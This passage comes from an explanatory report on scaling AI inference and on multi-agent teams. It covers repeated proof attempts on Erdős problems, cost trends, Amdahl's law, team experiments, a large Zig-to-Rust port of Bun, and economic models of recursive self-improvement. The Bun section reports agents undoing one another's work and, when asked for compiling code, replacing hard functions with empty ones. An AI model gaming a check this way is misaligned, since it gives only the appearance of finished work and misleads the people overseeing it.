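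The repeated attempts also show how much p varies between problems. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of two others. Its 172 completed attempts at the remaining conjectures covered 56 of them, and all failed. If each of those attempts had a 2 percent chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3 percent of the time, so the typical chance was probably below 2 percent. Some of the 56 conjectures may have a higher chance, since none had more than five attempts.

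Successful attempts at the same conjecture sometimes used different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six solutions to one conjecture used three different arguments, and that the four solutions to another also used three. The two solutions to a third were essentially the same.

Some failures may have occurred because writing a checkable proof in Lean can take more work than finding the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

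Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. So a conjecture that Astra failed to solve several times at these budgets could still be solved with a better model or a larger budget, or by a person.

### Why long tasks need checks along the way

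A proof attempt can run for 20 hours, and most long tasks have no Lean program at the end. A simple model by Toby Ord, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarises, helps to estimate what repeated attempts would cost there. It assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute that the task would take a person:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of the task ÷ 50 percent time horizon)

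An agent has a 1/16 chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon, so it needs 16 full attempts on average, or 64 horizons of work. If something can check the work after every quarter, the agent needs an average of two tries per quarter, or eight horizons in total. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, the agent needs an average of about 10,000 horizons of work if it restarts from the beginning after each failure, but only 20 if each tenth can be checked.

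There are still few measured curves of success against spending on long tasks. METR (2026) describes summarising such a curve by either the score once more spending stops helping or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The first measure has no clear value if the curve never levels off, and the second has none if the model can't reach the fixed score however much is spent. Adamczewski and Bloom leave a systematic curve for the Erdős problems to future work.

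METR's charts of time horizon against cost suggest that the first dollars help most. In a comment on a Redwood Research article, Ord estimated by eye that some models' horizons at first grew as fast as the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by 32. The same curves rose slowly at high budgets. Ord also points out that METR may have stopped its GPT-5 run before the gains ended.

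### The dispute over cost

Ord's general argument is that inference is an expensive way to improve results. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, he objects to how people read charts that put cost on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the last, even though it looks like steady progress.

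Ord's main example is OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model. As Epoch AI retells the argument, 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. The gain from training was about half as large, so training would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which users have to pay for every time.

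Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts have few data points, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. It mainly argues that the burden doesn't last. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months.

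Other estimates of the fall are at least as high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The fall of 47 percent a quarter that Epoch AI reported in September 2026, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, comes to a yearly factor of

1 ÷ 0.53⁴ ≈ 13.

At this rate, the cost of a given result falls tenfold in 11 months, so waiting that long has the same effect as multiplying the budget by ten. A result that takes $50,000 of inference today would cost about $3,800 in a year and $300 in two.

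Epoch AI says that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them but seem less reliable elsewhere. Epoch AI expects cheaper models to keep catching up, but the newest models could become more expensive to use if chips run short. A falling price also doesn't help with a problem that no existing model can solve.

Redwood Research disputes a related claim of Ord's, that agents' hourly costs are rising exponentially. It compared the costs of models and people on the same METR tasks and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each new model's 50 percent horizon had not increased. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs can still rise because models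 are doing longer tasks. A week of work takes a model more tokens than an hour of work, just as it takes a person more time, but this doesn't mean that the same task has become more expensive.

The cap is strong evidence that recent progress on these tasks didn't depend on ever larger budgets. Ord is still right that any one model's gains become expensive at the top of its range. The disagreement matters most to someone who needs a result this year and can't wait for the price to fall.

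### What a tenfold budget buys

The last column below spreads each gain evenly over the tenfold steps in compute.

| Test | What increased | Compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, checked by tests | Attempts | 250 times | 15.9% to 56% | 17 |
| Mathematics, perfect checker | Attempts | 100 times | 82.9% to 98.4% | 8 |
| The same mathematics, best selection method | Attempts | 100 times | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.5 |
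| AIME, o1 | Length of reasoning | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 preview | Samples | 172 times | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 |
| Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts and budgets | about 11 times | 3% to 7% | 4 |

On tasks with checkable answers, making ten times as many attempts helps most when success is rare but possible. It can more than double the number of problems solved, as it did for the Erdős conjectures, even if that adds few points to the score. On problems of medium difficulty for the model, the gain is perhaps 10 to 20 points. There is almost no gain on problems that the model nearly always solves or never solves.

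When answers can't be checked, making ten times as many attempts barely improves the result once there are already about 100. Longer reasoning can help more, because the model may notice its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1, for example, had no outside checker during its AIME test. But OpenAI developed that skill on subjects such as mathematics, where training software can mark the answers. It is much less clear that the skill carries over to writing a business plan or a research report.

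Choosing the best attempt is also harder for such work than it was in the mathematics tests. Two reports are never identical, so a program can't pick the most common answer, and a person has to read them. If each attempt takes 15 minutes to check, checking ten takes two and a half hours, which isn't worthwhile for a task the person could have done in one hour.

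## Testing whether many copies together can do what one cannot

Copies can make repeated attempts at a task, where each does the whole task alone and the operator keeps one result, or they can divide the task among themselves. Dividing the work might let them finish in a week what would take one copy a year, or handle more material than fits in one copy's context. But the parts have to fit together, and joining them takes work that repeated attempts don't need.

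### Amdahl's law

Nearly every task has some steps that must wait for earlier ones. If n copies share a fraction f of the work equally, and one copy does the rest in order, the team is faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a task takes one copy 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split among copies. A million copies finish the split part in under a second, but the other five hours remain, so the team finishes at most 20 times faster than one copy would.

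| Copies | Half of the task divisible | 95 percent divisible | 99 percent divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 17 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 100 |

The first 20 copies make the 95 percent task about ten times faster, and the next 999,980 can only double that.

The law assumes a task of fixed size, but a larger team may take on a larger task. Ten thousand agents can read 10,000 company reports in the time one agent reads one, and the ceiling of 20 does not limit how much they read. The law also leaves out coordination. Each extra copy needs instructions, and someone has to combine its work with the rest, so adding copies beyond some number can make a team slower.

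### Research output and the number of researchers

Economists usually describe research with a different rule. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which is often written so that the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power:

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

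When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 1,000 times as fast. With λ at 0.3, the same increases give factors of only 4 and 63. Both values are illustrative. One reason for the loss is that researchers duplicate each other's work, and a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing.

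Under this rule, returns diminish but never reach a ceiling. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers who want to double the productivity of a robot factory. If one team needs a year, doing it in ten minutes means working about 53,000 times faster. With λ at 0.5, the rule implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

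### Running copies faster

Faster copies avoid part of this problem. If every copy runs ten times as fast, the steps that have to happen in order take a tenth of the time. In the Jones model with λ at 0.5, having ten times as many researchers speeds up progress about threefold, while having the same researchers work ten times as fast speeds it up tenfold.

Running each copy faster reduces the rack's total output, however. By the estimates given earlier, the rack of 72 chips that serves Kimi K2.6 can run 10,000 copies at 36 tokens per second each or 100 copies at 124. The faster setting produces about 97 percent fewer tokens in total. Even so, by Amdahl's law, the 100 fast copies would finish a task that is 95 percent divisible almost three times as fast as the 10,000 slow ones. The slow copies would finish first only if more than about 99.6 percent of the task were divisible.

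An operator can't speed up each copy very much on current hardware. Without speculative decoding, the fixed delay at each decoding step limits that rack to about 200 tokens per second per copy. Faster copies also wait just as long as slower ones for a training run, a slow software test or a growing cell culture.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system in which a lead agent plans a search, hands parts of it to other agents, each with its own context, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the others, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system split up the list and found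 the correct answers, while the single agent searched one item after another and failed.

The team had a much larger token budget. In Anthropic's data, an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Some of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from extra inference that one agent could have used too. Anthropic, which sells the system, also chose the test that produced the 90.2 percent figure.

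Early versions divided the work poorly, starting 50 helpers for simple questions. When told vaguely to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Running helpers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions, but the lead agent still had to wait for the slowest helper in each group. Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suitable because they have fewer independent parts.

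In a larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program simply puts their outputs together. A centralised team has a lead agent, the agents in a decentralised team talk to one another, and a hybrid team combines these two arrangements. Teams had up to four agents. The researchers gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to compensate for the team's parallel work.

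| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

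The average over all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Small differences in the command-line and software rows mean little, because those tests used only 20 tasks each.

The financial questions divided naturally among agents. One could read news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural division. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

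Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. But decentralised teams still gained slightly on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time. Their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back to test it.

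In their experiments, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose lead agent checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the agents' logs, rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams had an average success rate of 37.0 percent, against 46.6 percent for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. These independent teams had no way to choose the best answer, so the results aren't evidence against repeated attempts with a good checker.

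### Teams and single agents on equal token budgets

Kim and colleagues compared single agents and teams at equal rounds of reasoning, but teams still needed an estimated 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared them at equal numbers of thinking tokens instead, testing three families of models on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better.

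Tran and Kiela explain this result with information theory. When one agent summarises its findings for another, the summary can lose information about the original material but can't add any. A single agent that uses its whole context perfectly therefore has an advantage. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent handles its context poorly, as it may with very long texts, or when the team gets more compute.

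*PACE* (2026) compares the two studies and reports the gap at each token budget. With 100 thinking tokens, teams that debated their answers led single agents by about 8 percentage points, but the limit cut off both sides' reasoning. Single agents led by about 1 point with 500 tokens and by 2 to 4 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. These questions are far smaller than a software project, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for teams on work too large for one agent's context.

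For building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again. Total token use rose throughout. A team of eight won't necessarily finish soonest or build the best application.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

The port of Bun in May 2026 was a much larger job. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, and it had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He supervised about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

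Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should look in Rust. Agents then wrote a second guide, on how the program uses memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong.

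About two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing one another's work with commands that affected the whole shared folder. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the project. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He corrected the workflow instructions and let the agents make the fixes.

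The translation was the easiest part to divide. Agents began it on 4 May, and by shortly after midnight on 6 May they had a Rust version with about 16,000 compiler errors. Getting it to work on every platform took another eight days. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and because the tests were in TypeScript, they worked for both versions. The old program also defined what the new one should do. Few projects start with such a complete specification and such thorough tests.

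All tests passed before Sumner merged the code, but users and developers later found 19 bugs that the port had introduced. The team fixed them, and by Sumner's count the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his estimate of the time saved is not independent. There is outside evidence that the port is in use, because the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that he found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code (Willison, 2026).

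The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read far more. Customers would have paid about $165,000 for this. At 30 tokens per second, one copy would need about 266 days just to write that much. The port is therefore good evidence that a team can save time on a project that can be split up and reliably checked. It is weaker evidence that a team can solve problems that one copy can't, since one copy could translate any of the files.

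### Many agents and the pace of research

Anthropic has run many more agents, reporting roughly 30,000 at once in September 2026, but it has not found a sustained doubling of its research pace that it attributes to AI. By contrast, *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic had risen eightfold by 2026, and that Claude wrote 80 percent of the code.

Research could have become 50 percent faster without doubling in speed. Still, a rough calculation shows that the agents can't simply be counted as researchers. Suppose a company with 3,000 researchers adds 30,000 agents, each as useful as a person. With λ at 0.5, progress would be √11, or about 3.3, times as fast. If its speed doesn't even double, then each agent does less than a researcher, extra researchers help less than λ at 0.5 implies, or a shortage of something else is limiting progress. Much more code with little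 more research would also fit the GitHub study described earlier, in which coding activity rose far more than releases did.

### The argument for faster AI research

Some people nonetheless expect a large AI workforce to accelerate AI research, which would in turn produce a better workforce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls AI that can build itself a potentially major development in the history of technology. The full argument has five premises:

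1. AI systems learn to do an AI researcher's work as well as a person, at no greater cost.
2. A developer can run far more copies than it could hire people.
3. More researchers improve algorithms faster.
4. Better algorithms make the copies more capable, or allow more of them to run on the same chips.
5. The added research capacity outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

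If all five hold, progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They quote the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good's conclusion needs more than the first premise, because even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

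Evidence for the first premise is growing but incomplete. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August. The chart shows heavy use but doesn't measure how much the research improved. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, discuss the common observation that agents contribute to research on their own but solve only the easiest problems. They compare such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, sending more robots clears those branches sooner but leaves the higher apples for people.

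The second premise has better support, since a 1-gigawatt site could run an estimated 0.4 to 2 million frontier agents. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading developers will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The fourth premise also has historical support. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Most of the dispute is about whether adding researchers helps enough, and whether that help more than offsets the growing difficulty of the work.

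### Agents and experiments compete for chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so an automated researcher needs chips for its experiments as well as chips to run on. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute developers use to run automated researchers.

Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of agents and experiments, and that a company uses 10 percent of its research chips for agents. Raising that share to half, the best split under this formula, would make progress only 1.67 times as fast, because fewer chips would be left for experiments. Software that runs four times as many agents on the same chips would double the rate of progress. The gain would be smaller if agents were a poorer substitute for experiments than this formula assumes.

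Skilled agents could ease the problem by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, and better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. How far this can go is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

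Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in order. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each run. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

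For example, suppose that existing tools let at most 10,000 automated researchers work together usefully, and that better tools raise this limit by half each year. A population that starts at 1,000 and triples every year will pass the limit in a little over three years. After that, the useful workforce grows by only half each year, no matter how many more copies the company runs.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual argument for an explosion is unaffected. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

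There are good replies, and Trammell makes several of them himself. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, so new colleagues don't each need years of training. This could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Each copy can also become smarter, and none will leave to start a competing company. Copies are too similar at present, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers could train copies to think differently from one another.

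Agents can also research better coordination tools, but that work has the same limits as any other research. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to organise them, so past growth gives little information about where the limit lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The Bun port couldn't test this because it used at most 64 agents at a time on already well-defined work.

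### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

For acceleration to sustain itself, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms has to lead, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement of more than 1 percent. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9 percent. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for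 self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9 percent instead of 15, it has roughly 0.6 of the necessary strength. If that strength stayed constant, a 1 percent improvement from some other source would eventually become

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 percent.

Progress would then depend on continued growth in staff and chips, but each increase would go further.

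The 9 percent is the weakest number in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues base it on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and faster engineering doesn't always mean faster research. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in its research pace, which suggests the true figure could be lower. But the estimate averages over a period when agents improved quickly, so the current figure could be higher.

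Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Suppose that training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and that agents can improve only one. Cutting that stage's compute by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by just under half, and further improvements to it can save little more. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Agents may also get much better at improving algorithms, where tests are quick, without becoming much better at work whose results are hard to check.

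Revenue creates another feedback loop that could relieve some of these shortages. More capable systems bring in revenue, which developers spend on chips for training, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main estimate because they expect it to be slower. Some experiments would also still have to be done one after another.

In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, review reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft.
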